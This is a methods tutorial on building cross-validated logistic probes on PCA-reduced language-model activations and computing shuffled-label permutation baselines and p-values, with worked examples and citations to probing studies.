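# Shuffled-label baselines for cross-validated logistic probes on reduced activations

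## What does it mean to say that a label can be decoded from a model's activations?

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as its input. To find out whether the activations carry information about some property of the network's input, such as the grammatical role of a word or the truth of a sentence, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from them while the network stays fixed. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training set, researchers say that the property is decodable at that layer.

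A probe's score needs a baseline, because a flexible probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the property. One common way to get a baseline is to repeat the whole procedure with the labels randomly shuffled among the examples. The scores from these repetitions form the shuffled-label baseline, and a real result should be clearly above it.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on each layer of several image-recognition networks. They introduced the name "probes" for these classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at many points. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the same idea in language research to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict linguistic properties from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words.

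### From a statement to an activation

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built a dataset of true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," by filling one template with different cities and countries. They kept the statements simple and uncontroversial so that they could study how language models represent truth separately from how much the models know. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 of these statements, half of them true, to probe Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model with 32 layers.

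The model splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer and token position, it computes a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an activation.

Poulis and colleagues took the activation at the final full stop. In a model of this type, the activation at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so only the last one can reflect the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark had an experimental reason for a similar choice. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a false statement that put Chicago in Canada, replaced single activations with those from a run on the true statement about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Activations at the end of the statement were among the few whose replacement changed the answer. The exact position still matters. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word instead of the full stop, the activations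 sometimes clustered by that word, so all statements ending in "China" fell into one cluster, whether true or false.

The analysis does not use the network after its activations are recorded. The data for one layer form a table with 1,594 rows, 4,096 columns of numbers, and one column that marks each statement as true (1) or false (0).

### The logistic probe and its penalty

A logistic probe turns an activation h into a probability that the statement is true:

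p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 entries of h, and b is a single number added to the weighted sum. The result, z = w·h + b, is the probe's raw score. A raw score of 0 gives a probability p of 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. The probe classifies a statement as true when p exceeds 0.5, which happens when the activation lies on one particular side of a flat boundary. Poulis and colleagues subtracted the average activation first and left out b, so their boundary passes through the average of the training data. They call w the "truth direction" of the layer.

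Training means choosing w and b to minimise a loss over n training examples:

L(w, b) = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability and grows steeply as that probability approaches zero. The last term, the L2 penalty, is the squared length of w multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. The loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, and when λ is above zero, the same data lead to the same w.

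The penalty matters most when a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly. If a true statement has a raw score of 2, its loss is 0.127. Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score to 20 and reduces the loss to about two billionths. Without a penalty, the loss can always fall further, so w grows without limit. Marks and Tegmark note that its direction converges to that of the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes. The penalty increases with the size of w, so adding it puts the minimum at a finite w. A larger λ gives smaller weights and less extreme probabilities.

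The penalty also affects which patterns the probe relies on. If the activations vary only slightly along some direction, the probe needs large weights to use it, and the penalty discourages large weights. Directions with wide variation need smaller weights, so they are penalised less. Rescaling the entries of the activation changes how much each direction is penalised, so a description of the probe should include both the value of λ and the preprocessing. Poulis and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, an optimiser setting that also shrinks the weights.

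A probe can predict well even if w does not point along the direction in which the network represents truth. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the direction of a second feature, unrelated to truth, is not orthogonal to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel the interference, and the tilted vector predicts well.

### Three ways to score a probe

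Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. It can be misleading when one class is much larger than the other. If 90 of 100 statements are true, a probe that ignores the activation and labels every statement "true" has an accuracy of 90%.

Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of correct answers in each of the two classes. Someone who guesses "true" a fraction q of the time gets q of the true statements right and 1 − q of the false ones, so the average is one half for any q.

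AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the raw scores. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, so the scores separate the two classes perfectly but with the labels reversed.

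Nominal chance is the score to expect from guessing without looking at the activations.

| Metric | Nominal chance, half the statements true | Nominal chance, 90% of the statements true |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 90%, by always answering "true" |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A probe can have a high AUROC but poor balanced accuracy. Adding a large constant to every raw score doesn't change the AUROC, but the probe then classifies every statement as true and its balanced accuracy drops to 50%. A high AUROC therefore shows that the probe orders the statements well, but not whether its threshold is right.

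### Why training accuracy proves nothing

Suppose a researcher has 300 statements, each with an activation of 4,096 entries, and labels them +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A probe whose raw score equals the label on every statement must satisfy 300 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 weights and b. If no activation is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for every possible set of labels. A probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy on these statements whether the labels record their truth, the coin tosses, or whether the city's name has an even number of letters.

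The 1,116 training statements of Poulis and colleagues fall well within this regime. Even when the examples moderately outnumber the entries, a linear probe can still fit many arbitrary labellings. A strong penalty may prevent a perfect fit, but a weak one does little to prevent one. Alain and Bengio warned in their 2016 paper that if a probe has so many features that it can fit random labels, its measurements mean nothing. They recommended using fewer features, partly for this reason and partly because some of their layers had millions.

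Accuracy on held-out data distinguishes truth labels from coin tosses. A rule fitted to coin tosses for one set of statements can't predict the tosses for another, so its expected accuracy there is 50%. Poulis and colleagues therefore held out 478 statements for testing.

A held-out score needs a reference level before it can be interpreted. Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that ends with a score of 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Nominal chance is the average score from guessing, and individual results vary around it. Someone guessing on 478 balanced statements will typically score about 2.3 percentage points away from 50%, and on 60 statements about 6.5 points away. Nominal chance also doesn't account for the researcher's preprocessing, penalty and way of dividing the data. Running the same procedure on labels known to be meaningless does, so it gives a more relevant reference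 level. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a robot-control model, comparing probes of increasing flexibility on real and shuffled labels, and found a large gap even for the most flexible probes.

### What a decodability claim asserts

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that a claim such as "truth is decodable from Llama" becomes falsifiable only after the researcher fixes the model, the location within it, the feature, and the distribution of inputs. Their definition adds a loss and a tolerance ε. A feature is linearly represented at a layer if some weights and bias give an expected loss over the distribution of at most ε. When the loss counts mistakes, the expected loss is one minus the accuracy. With ε = 0.05, the claim about truth becomes that some linear rule at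 this layer of this model labels statements of this type with at least 95% accuracy.

The definition refers to a distribution because, on a fixed list of 300 statements, even labels assigned by coin toss would count as decodable. It requires only that a good rule exists. One probe with a high held-out score is evidence of such a rule, whereas a low score may only mean that the researcher had too few examples or chose a poor penalty. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore describe inferring a property's absence from low accuracy as a misuse of probing.

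The choice of label, probe and layer can each change whether a label counts as decodable. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours". The kind of probe also matters. If a label depends on whether two yes-or-no features agree, no linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly, but a small nonlinear network can. Results also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found near-perfect AUROC for the city statements from layer 4 onwards, but only about 0.65 at layer 12 for the correctness of one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52."

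Decoding results most often mislead because of the dataset. When Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on plain city statements and applied them to negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning that the probes had almost completely reversed true and false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a feature tracking how closely the city and country are associated would behave this way, because a strong association makes a plain statement likely to be true and a negated one likely to be false. The early-layer probes did decode the label on the plain statements, but it was a mistake to call what they picked up "truth".

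Bhardwaj and colleagues use *weak decodability* to mean that a probe scores well on held-out data from the training distribution, and *strong decodability* to mean that the same probe, without retraining, still gives the right answer after someone deliberately changes the inputs the label depends on. Their probe for a robot's progress through its task explained 95% of the variance in the ordinary setting, but its output barely changed when they switched the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple. A cross-validated score on one dataset, with or without a shuffled-label baseline, tests weak decodability.

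People often use "decodable" to mean one of two stronger claims. The first is that the model *computes* the label, which decoding alone does not show. Alain and Bengio point out that a layer cannot contain more information about the label than the input did, so a linear probe measures how accessible that information is to a linear classifier. Accessibility can improve without any training. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that randomly initialised layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A label may also be decodable because it was already easy to read from the input, or because the probe itself assembles it from simpler features.

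The other claim is that the model *uses* the label to produce its output. Lee and colleagues treat this as a separate hypothesis, which a researcher tests by altering the activation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. A model may not use a label that can be decoded from its activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found an overlap of only about 12% between the features that a truth probe weighted most and those to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive.

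## How is a five-fold logistic probe on reduced features built and scored?

Poulis and colleagues could set aside 478 of their 1,594 statements for testing and still train on more than a thousand. When a researcher has only a few hundred examples, a small test set gives a noisy score and a large one leaves too little data for training. Five-fold cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. The researcher divides the data into five parts, called folds, trains a probe on four of them and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each fold has been the test set once.

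In an invented example, a researcher has 200 statements about an obscure subject, 100 true and 100 false, and a language model with 32 layers whose activations have 4,096 entries. At each layer, the researcher reduces the activations to k = 20 features and runs a five-fold logistic probe with 40 statements per fold. At the best layer, the probe's held-out accuracy is 0.58, or 116 of the 200 statements classified correctly.

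For a single layer, the procedure is as follows.

1. Record the activation of every statement at that layer and at a fixed token position. The result is a table with 200 rows and 4,096 columns.
2. Divide the statements into five folds of 40, each with 20 true and 20 false statements.
3. Set one fold aside. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each of the 4,096 columns over the other 160 statements, then subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.
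4. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on these 160 scaled rows to find the 20 directions along which they vary most. Replace each row with its 20 coordinates along those directions.
5. Train the logistic probe on the 160 short rows and their labels.
6. Apply the same means, standard deviations, directions and probe weights to the 40 statements set aside, and compare the predictions with the labels.
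7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other four folds and combine the results.

Steps 3 to 5 must not use the 40 test statements. Although PCA needs no labels, fitting it on all 200 rows would leak information about the test activations into the features.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, used the same sequence of scaling, PCA and a penalised logistic probe to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. The model runs its layers four times per token. Kirin averaged the activations over token positions and concatenated those from three layers in each pass, which gave 24,576 entries per answer before PCA.

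Other researchers read a single position. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes a command to an outside tool. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also used the last prompt token, to identify the language of a maths problem, but "last prompt token" was ambiguous for one of their four models. That model's prompt format ends with a marker that opens its reasoning, and the activations just before and just after the marker had an average cosine similarity of only 0.645, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. "Last token" may therefore not be precise enough for a reader who wants to repeat a probe.

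### Stratified and grouped folds

Folds are stratified when each has the same class proportions as the whole dataset. A purely random split could put 26 true statements in a test fold of 40, leaving 74 true and 86 false ones for training. The probe would then be biased towards "false" and tested on mostly true statements. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) attributes a downward bias in test scores to such shifts, and exact stratification removed it.

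Grouped folds keep related examples in the same fold. If the 200 statements were 100 facts in two phrasings each, a random split would often put one phrasing in training and the other in the test fold, and the probe could succeed by recognising the fact. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) kept both answers to a question on the same side of the split, because a probe could otherwise use the shared question text in this way. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) kept the prose and poetry versions of each prompt together. Kirin found that the results in one of his earlier papers were inflated because he had built several rows from each source item and then split the rows at random.

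The right group depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, advise deciding what will be new when someone uses the classifier and holding out units of that kind. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Some labels rule out the natural grouping. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) kept speakers separate between training and test folds for its classification tasks, except when the label was the speaker's identity. A probe can't identify a speaker who is absent from its training data, so for this task the paper used ordinary stratified folds and interpreted the score as recognition of known speakers.

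Grouping can conflict with stratification, because groups differ in size and in their mix of classes. The tool-error researchers split their 96 groups almost evenly, into one fold of 20 and four of 19. For steps of the task where the training folds contained too few groups or only one class, they used a probe trained on all steps together. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026), which probes a protein-structure model with proteins as groups, skips any fold whose training part has no positive examples. These rules are reasonable, but skipping a fold leaves some examples without a test score.

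### From 4,096 entries to one raw score

Steps 3 to 5 produce a chain of three simple operations. For an activation x,

x̃ = (x − m) / s, z = W x̃, p = sigmoid(w·z + b).

Here m and s are the vectors of training means and standard deviations, and the division is entry by entry. W is a 20 × 4,096 matrix whose rows are principal directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The 160 training points vary around their mean in at most 159 directions, so k can't usefully exceed 159.

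The raw score w·z + b is still a weighted sum of the original entries plus a constant, with weights (Wᵀw) / s on the full activation. The reduced probe is therefore a linear probe on all 4,096 entries whose weights on the scaled activation must be a combination of the 20 principal directions. Any pattern at right angles to all 20 has no effect on the score. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) trained probes on 64 principal components, giving numerical stability as one reason for the reduction, and used a similar conversion to compare probes from different datasets, each with its own components.

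In the invented example, the labels determine only 21 numbers, the 20 weights and b, because the 20 directions come from the activations alone. For a probe on the full activation, the labels would determine 4,097. An activation can also be shortened by multiplying it by a table of random numbers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used this method to get 64 features for a control probe. A random table does not depend on the data, so it can't carry information from the test fold.

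Without scaling, the L2 penalty favours entries that vary widely, so *Temporal Preference Concepts* scales its 2,560 entries. Scaling also affects PCA, which is based on variation. Without it, the leading directions would mostly reflect the few entries with the largest numbers. But scaling is not always essential. Punglia and colleagues left their activations unscaled, and their probes still identified the eleven languages in their data with 100% accuracy.

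Most of these researchers describe the penalty with a setting called C, the inverse of its strength. In the software library scikit-learn, C multiplies the sum of the losses over the training examples. The loss given earlier uses the average instead, so λ = 1/(nC), and the same C gives a weaker penalty relative to the average loss when there are more training examples. With 160 training statements and C = 1, λ is 0.00625. Punglia and colleagues also used C = 1, but they had 2,200 training activations per fold, so their λ was about 14 times smaller.

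| Study | How the data are split | Scaling | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* | Five folds grouped by task | Yes | 1 |
| *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* | Five folds grouped by protein | Yes | 1 |
| Punglia and colleagues | Five folds grouped by problem | No | 1 |
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* | One 80/20 split by pair | Yes | 0.1 |
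| *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* | Five folds, stratified or grouped by prompt | Yes | Chosen from 30 values, with an L1 penalty (on the absolute size of the weights) |
| Kirin | Separate test questions, with five grouped folds for tuning | Yes, then PCA | Chosen together with k |

### Choosing k and the penalty

A researcher who tries many values of k and C and reports the best held-out score has used the test labels to choose them, so the score is too optimistic. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing k and C using only the training folds.

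Suppose the researcher in the invented example wants to compare four values of k and five values of C, which gives 20 combinations. The researcher sets aside one fold of 40 statements and divides the remaining 160 into five inner folds of 32. For each combination, the researcher holds out each inner fold in turn, fits the scaling, PCA and probe anew on the other 128 statements, and scores the probe on the 32 held out. The researcher then picks the combination with the best average score, refits all three steps on all 160 statements, and scores the result once on the 40. If the outer folds are grouped, the inner folds should be too.

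This takes 5 × 20 + 1 = 101 fits for each outer fold and 505 for each layer, instead of five. The chosen k may also differ between outer folds, say 20 in three of them and 50 in the other two. The final score then measures the whole procedure, including the choice of k, rather than a probe with one particular k.

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* chose C from 30 values using five inner folds, while the Boltz-1s study fixed C at 1 without a search. Both methods keep the test labels out of the choice, and fixing C in advance takes less computation, though the fixed value may be a poor one. In *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction*, Chachamovits (2026) chose C using the same cross-validated scores he reported, and he cautions that they are not independent estimates of performance.

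In the invented example, k = 20 and C = 1 are fixed from the start, but the researcher picks the layer with the highest of 32 held-out scores, so the reported 0.58 is likely to be somewhat too high. In *Why2Speak* (2026), the researchers avoided this by choosing the layer within the training data, although they used 70/30 splits instead of five folds.

### From five sets of predictions to one score

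Suppose the probes at the best layer label 24, 22, 25, 21 and 24 statements correctly in five folds of 40. The fold accuracies are 0.60, 0.55, 0.625, 0.525 and 0.60, and their average is 0.58. Pooling all 200 predictions also gives 116/200 = 0.58. For accuracy, the two methods always agree when the folds are the same size. When sizes differ, averaging gives each example in a small fold more weight than one in a large fold.

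For AUROC, the methods can disagree even with equal folds, because pooling compares raw scores from different probes. For example, two folds might each contain one true and one false statement. In the first fold, the true statement scores 1.2 and the false one 0.8. In the second, where the probe gives lower scores overall, the true statement scores −0.3 and the false one −0.9. Each fold has an AUROC of 1. Pooling them gives four true-false pairs, and in one of these the true statement at −0.3 scores below the false one at 0.8, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. In the example with 200 statements, 8,000 of the 10,000 pooled true-false pairs compare scores from different probes.

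*Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling can bias the AUROC strongly downwards. Averaging over folds removes this bias but varies more on small datasets. Holding out one true and one false statement at a time makes every comparison fair, but would need 10,000 probes per layer here. In practice, the size of the bias depends on the folds. In *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of eye movements, class-balanced folds removed most of it. The researchers also estimated how sensitive their classifiers' AUROC was to changes in the data. Across 565 of these estimates, pooling and averaging differed by a median of 0.002 and at most 0.051.

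Researchers often don't make clear how they combined the folds into a published score. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz found that papers and software packages combined folds in incompatible ways without discussing the details. The Boltz-1s researchers say they pooled the predictions and reported the best score over a set of thresholds. They advise reading that score as a measure of ranking, since no one would know the best threshold beforehand. Repeated cross-validation adds a choice between averaging the AUROCs and computing one AUROC from the averaged predictions. Chachamovits, who repeated his five folds 20 times, points out that these give different results.

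### Why five folds?

More folds leave more statements for training but require more probes. The table gives the numbers for the invented example.

| Folds | Training statements | Test statements per fold | Shared by any two training sets | Probes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 160 | 40 | 120 | 5 |
| 10 | 180 | 20 | 160 | 10 |
| 200 (leave-one-out) | 199 | 1 | 198 | 200 |

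A probe trained on 100 statements usually predicts less well than one trained on all 200, so two folds tend to understate how well a probe trained on the full dataset would perform. Five folds reduce this gap and ten reduce it further. Baygin and colleagues list low bias from training size as a property of leave-one-out, but note that its score can be unstable in small samples and that variance need not fall as the number of folds grows. Leave-one-out also can't be stratified. Holding out one true statement leaves 99 true and 100 false ones, which tilts the probe slightly towards the wrong answer each time. AUROC can't be computed on a single statement, so the researcher has to pool predictions across folds.

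Computing time matters more here than in ordinary cross-validation because a researcher must fit all the probes again for each shuffle of the labels. At 32 layers, each run takes 160 probes with five folds and 6,400 with leave-one-out.

The division into folds is arbitrary. Kirin measured how much activations added to a baseline built from the model's confidence and facts about the question. In his code, the assignment of questions to folds depended on how the computer broke ties. The gain in AUROC varied little over 31 random tie orders, from 0.052 to 0.064, but the 95% interval excluded zero in only 16 of them. Saving the fold assignment makes a result repeatable. Using the same assignment at every layer, as the researchers did in the audio study, prevents different splits from causing differences between layers.

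### How far off the score may be

In the invented example, the accuracies on the five folds have a standard deviation of 0.041. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.018, and the usual formula for a 90% interval then gives 0.58 ± 0.03. This calculation assumes that the five scores are independent, but they are correlated because any two of the probes share 120 of their 160 training statements, and every statement that tests one probe helps train the other four. The size of the correlation cannot be determined from the spread of the scores. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no formula can estimate the variance of a k-fold score without bias for every distribution of data.

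Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, showed the effect in a simulation with 90 examples, 1,000 features and a penalised logistic classifier. They used ten folds and computed the interval from the spread of the individual errors. The intervals should have missed the true error 10% of the time but missed it 31% of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. Their correction is also called nested cross-validation, but it estimates the variance of the score and does not choose k or C. For ordinary linear regression, they proved that cross-validation is better at estimating the average error over many possible training sets than the error of the one model fitted to the available data. The score of 0.58 is likewise best read as an estimate for the procedure at this sample size, since it comes from five different probes.

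Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the size of these errors. In each of 1,000 runs, he simulated two classes of data that a linear classifier could tell apart with 75% accuracy, ran cross-validation on a small sample, and compared the result with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new examples. His summary, which also draws on brain-imaging data, gives errors of about ±15 percentage points with 30 examples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. Each range covers the middle 90% of errors.

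The spread across folds suggested much smaller errors, as his simulations show:

| Examples | Leave-one-out: error implied by spread | Leave-one-out: actual error | 50 random splits: error implied by spread | 50 random splits: actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 | ±18.9 | ±3.4 | ±15.3 |
| 100 | ±7.4 | ±10.3 | ±2.0 | ±8.1 |
| 300 | ±4.1 | ±5.9 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 | ±2.9 | ±0.6 | ±2.1 |

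Overall, the implied error was 0.73 times the actual error for leave-one-out and 0.26 times the actual error for 50 random splits with 20% of the data held out. Repeating the splits made the score slightly more accurate, but it increased the apparent precision far more, because the formula treats the 50 overlapping splits as independent measurements.

Varoquaux then replaced the trained classifier with the best possible rule for his simulated data, which needs no training. The errors barely changed, so they came mainly from the small number of test examples. Rearranging the folds cannot remove this part of the error. For the invented example, interpolating between his figures for 100 and 300 examples gives roughly ±7 points, or a range from 0.51 to 0.65. Counting noise on 200 independent predictions would alone give almost ±6 points.

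When errors are this large, the researcher's choices can influence the result. Varoquaux took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the two labels in every other session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He ran almost 50 standard analyses, which differed in the classifier, the number of features and the amount of smoothing. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but some reached 57% with six sessions and 71% with four.

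## How is the shuffled-label floor computed, and what does it test?

A probe's score of 0.58 on 200 statements could be luck, as the highest of Varoquaux's scores were. To judge how likely that is, the researcher needs scores from the same procedure when the labels are unrelated to the activations. The researcher can get these by repeatedly shuffling the labels and rerunning the procedure.

### The null hypothesis

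The null hypothesis is that the labels are exchangeable given the activations. In the invented example, the researcher keeps the 200 activations fixed and randomly reassigns the 100 "true" and 100 "false" labels among them. If the labels are exchangeable, every assignment was equally probable, and the real labelling is one of about 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible ones. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) expresses the same idea in terms of the data, with all observations drawn independently from one distribution, whatever their label. The alternative is that the distribution differs between the two classes.

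This hypothesis is false if the labels are related to the activations in any way. For example, if true statements were slightly longer than false ones and the activations reflected length, a sensitive enough test would reject it. A rejection is therefore evidence that the labels and activations are related, but it doesn't identify the relation.

The hypothesis can also fail because of how the researcher built the dataset. If the 200 statements are 100 facts in two phrasings each, both phrasings always have the same label, so a shuffle that gives them different labels produces a dataset that could never have occurred. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) list the belief that permutation tests have no assumptions as a mistake. The tests need exchangeability, though not independence, so shuffling related examples has to take their groups into account.

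### Rerunning the whole procedure

For one layer, the researcher proceeds as follows.

1. Run the full procedure on the real labels and record the score, here 0.58.
2. Put the 200 labels in random order and assign them to the rows again. The activations and the number of labels in each class stay the same.
3. Repeat every step that used the labels: dividing the statements into folds, choosing k and the penalty, training the probes, and scoring them against the shuffled labels.
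4. Record the score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are B shuffled scores.

Step 3 has to include the tuning. If the researcher picked the best of five penalties for the real labels and then reused that penalty for every shuffle, the real run would have had five chances to score well and each shuffled run only one. Repeating the tuning can take much more computation. With k and C fixed, 200 shuffles take 1,000 extra probe fits per layer, compared with 101,000 for the nested search described earlier, which took 505 fits per layer.

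Shuffling the labels upsets the balance of stratified folds. A fold with 20 true and 20 false statements might have 24 and 16 afterwards. If the folds stayed the same, the real run would be the only one certain to have balanced folds. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2017) describes drawing new folds after each shuffle as standard practice in brain imaging. It also mentions an option that takes less computation, leaving the labels and folds in place and shuffling the activations. Both methods change which activations are in the training folds, so the researcher must refit the scaling and PCA after each shuffle. If the folds don't depend on the labels, the training activations are the same in every label shuffle, so the researcher can save the reduced features and refit only the probe.

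### Three procedures called a permutation test

Researchers use the same name for procedures that shuffle different labels.

| Labels shuffled | Probe refitted? | What a low p-value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All, before cross-validation | Yes | The labels are related to the activations in a way that the whole procedure can detect |
| Training labels only | Yes | Real training labels lead to better predictions of the real test labels than scrambled ones do |
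| Test labels only | No | One fixed set of predictions matches the test labels better than a random pairing would |

*Multivariate pattern analysis reveals anatomical connectivity differences between the left and right mesial temporal lobe epilepsy* shuffled the labels of all the brain images and repeated the entire cross-validation 10,000 times. *MVPANI*, a software toolkit for brain-imaging data, shuffles only the training labels, trains a classifier on them, and predicts the classes of the test samples. *MVPA permutation schemes* distinguishes "dataset-wise" shuffling, done once before cross-validation, from "fold-wise" shuffling, done separately in each fold.

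With a single split into training and test data, all three procedures control the false-positive rate, but they can give very different p-values. Suppose the only reduced feature is a yes-or-no feature that divides the 200 statements into two groups of 100, and that 90% of the statements in one group are true and 10% in the other. A probe that learns this rule has an accuracy of about 90%. Shuffling only the training labels will usually put slightly more "true" labels in one group than the other by chance. In a little under half of the shuffles, that is the mostly true group, so the probe learns the correct rule from meaningless labels and scores 90% on the real test labels. The p-value is therefore above 0.4 despite the strong relation between the feature and the labels. Shuffling the test labels as well removes that relation from the test data, so a score of 90% almost never occurs. With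 more features, a probe trained on shuffled labels is less likely to learn the correct rule by chance.

In cross-validation, shuffling only the test labels has a different weakness: it ignores the probe's ability to fit whatever pattern the shuffled labels happen to contain. Suppose the probes use the same yes-or-no feature, but 58 statements in the first group and 42 in the second are true. The five probes predict "true" for the first group and "false" for the second, which gives 116 correct answers, or 0.58. If the researcher keeps these predictions fixed, a shuffle reaches 0.58 only when it puts at least 58 "true" labels in the first group, which happens about 1.7% of the time. If the researcher refits the probes, a shuffle that puts at least 58 in the second group also reaches 0.58, because the probes then predict "true" for that group and "false" for the first. This doubles the correct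 figure to about 3.4%.

Shuffling training labels separately in each fold causes another problem. The same statement may be labelled "true" when training one probe and "false" when training another, which no single relabelling of the dataset could produce. *Cross-validation and permutations in MVPA* (2021) compared permutation strategies in simulations of brain-imaging data. The only valid strategy was to re-estimate the entire cross-validation error on each permuted dataset. "Shuffled-label floor" below refers to this full procedure.

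### The p-value and the added ones

Let b be the number of shuffled scores at or above the real one. The permutation p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The added ones in (b + 1)/(B + 1) count the real run. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score and the B shuffled scores come from the same process, so the real score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to B + 1. Its chance of ranking in the top b + 1 is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1).

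Phipson and Smyth derive this in another way. Let π be the unknown probability that a random shuffle scores at least as high as the real labels. For a given π, b has a binomial distribution, and under the null hypothesis π itself is uniform between 0 and 1. Averaging over π gives

P(b) = ∫₀¹ C(B, b) π^b (1 − π)^(B−b) dπ = 1/(B + 1)

for every b from 0 to B, where C(B, b) is the number of ways to choose b shuffles out of B. The probability of a count of b or less is again (b + 1)/(B + 1).

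Many researchers report b/B instead. It is an unbiased estimate of π, but using it as a p-value produces more false positives because it ignores the estimate's uncertainty. A test that rejects when b/B ≤ α has a false-positive rate of (⌊αB⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

| Shuffles (B) | Smallest possible p | Largest b with p ≤ 0.05 | False-positive rate at α = 0.05 when using b/B |
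|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 200 | 1/201 ≈ 0.0050 | 9 | 5.5% |

The error matters most when b is 0, because b/B is then zero and remains significant after any correction for multiple tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none of them differed between the groups. In a model with 32 layers and 20 shuffles per layer, 1.5 layers on average would have a p-value of zero even if no layer's activations were related to the labels.

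The formula very slightly overestimates the p-value when a random shuffle can reproduce the real labelling. This makes no practical difference with 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible labellings. With ten statements, half of them true, there are only 252 possible labellings, so a valid p-value can't fall below 1/252 however many shuffles are run.

Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) reports an objection by the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso. If the labels are related to the activations, the real score doesn't come from the same distribution as the shuffled scores, so it shouldn't be counted among them. This objection is fair if the aim is to estimate π, but the false-positive rate concerns only the case in which the null hypothesis is true, and in that case the real score does come from the same distribution. Brainder also considers adding one to the numerator and denominator the most suitable solution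 in practice.

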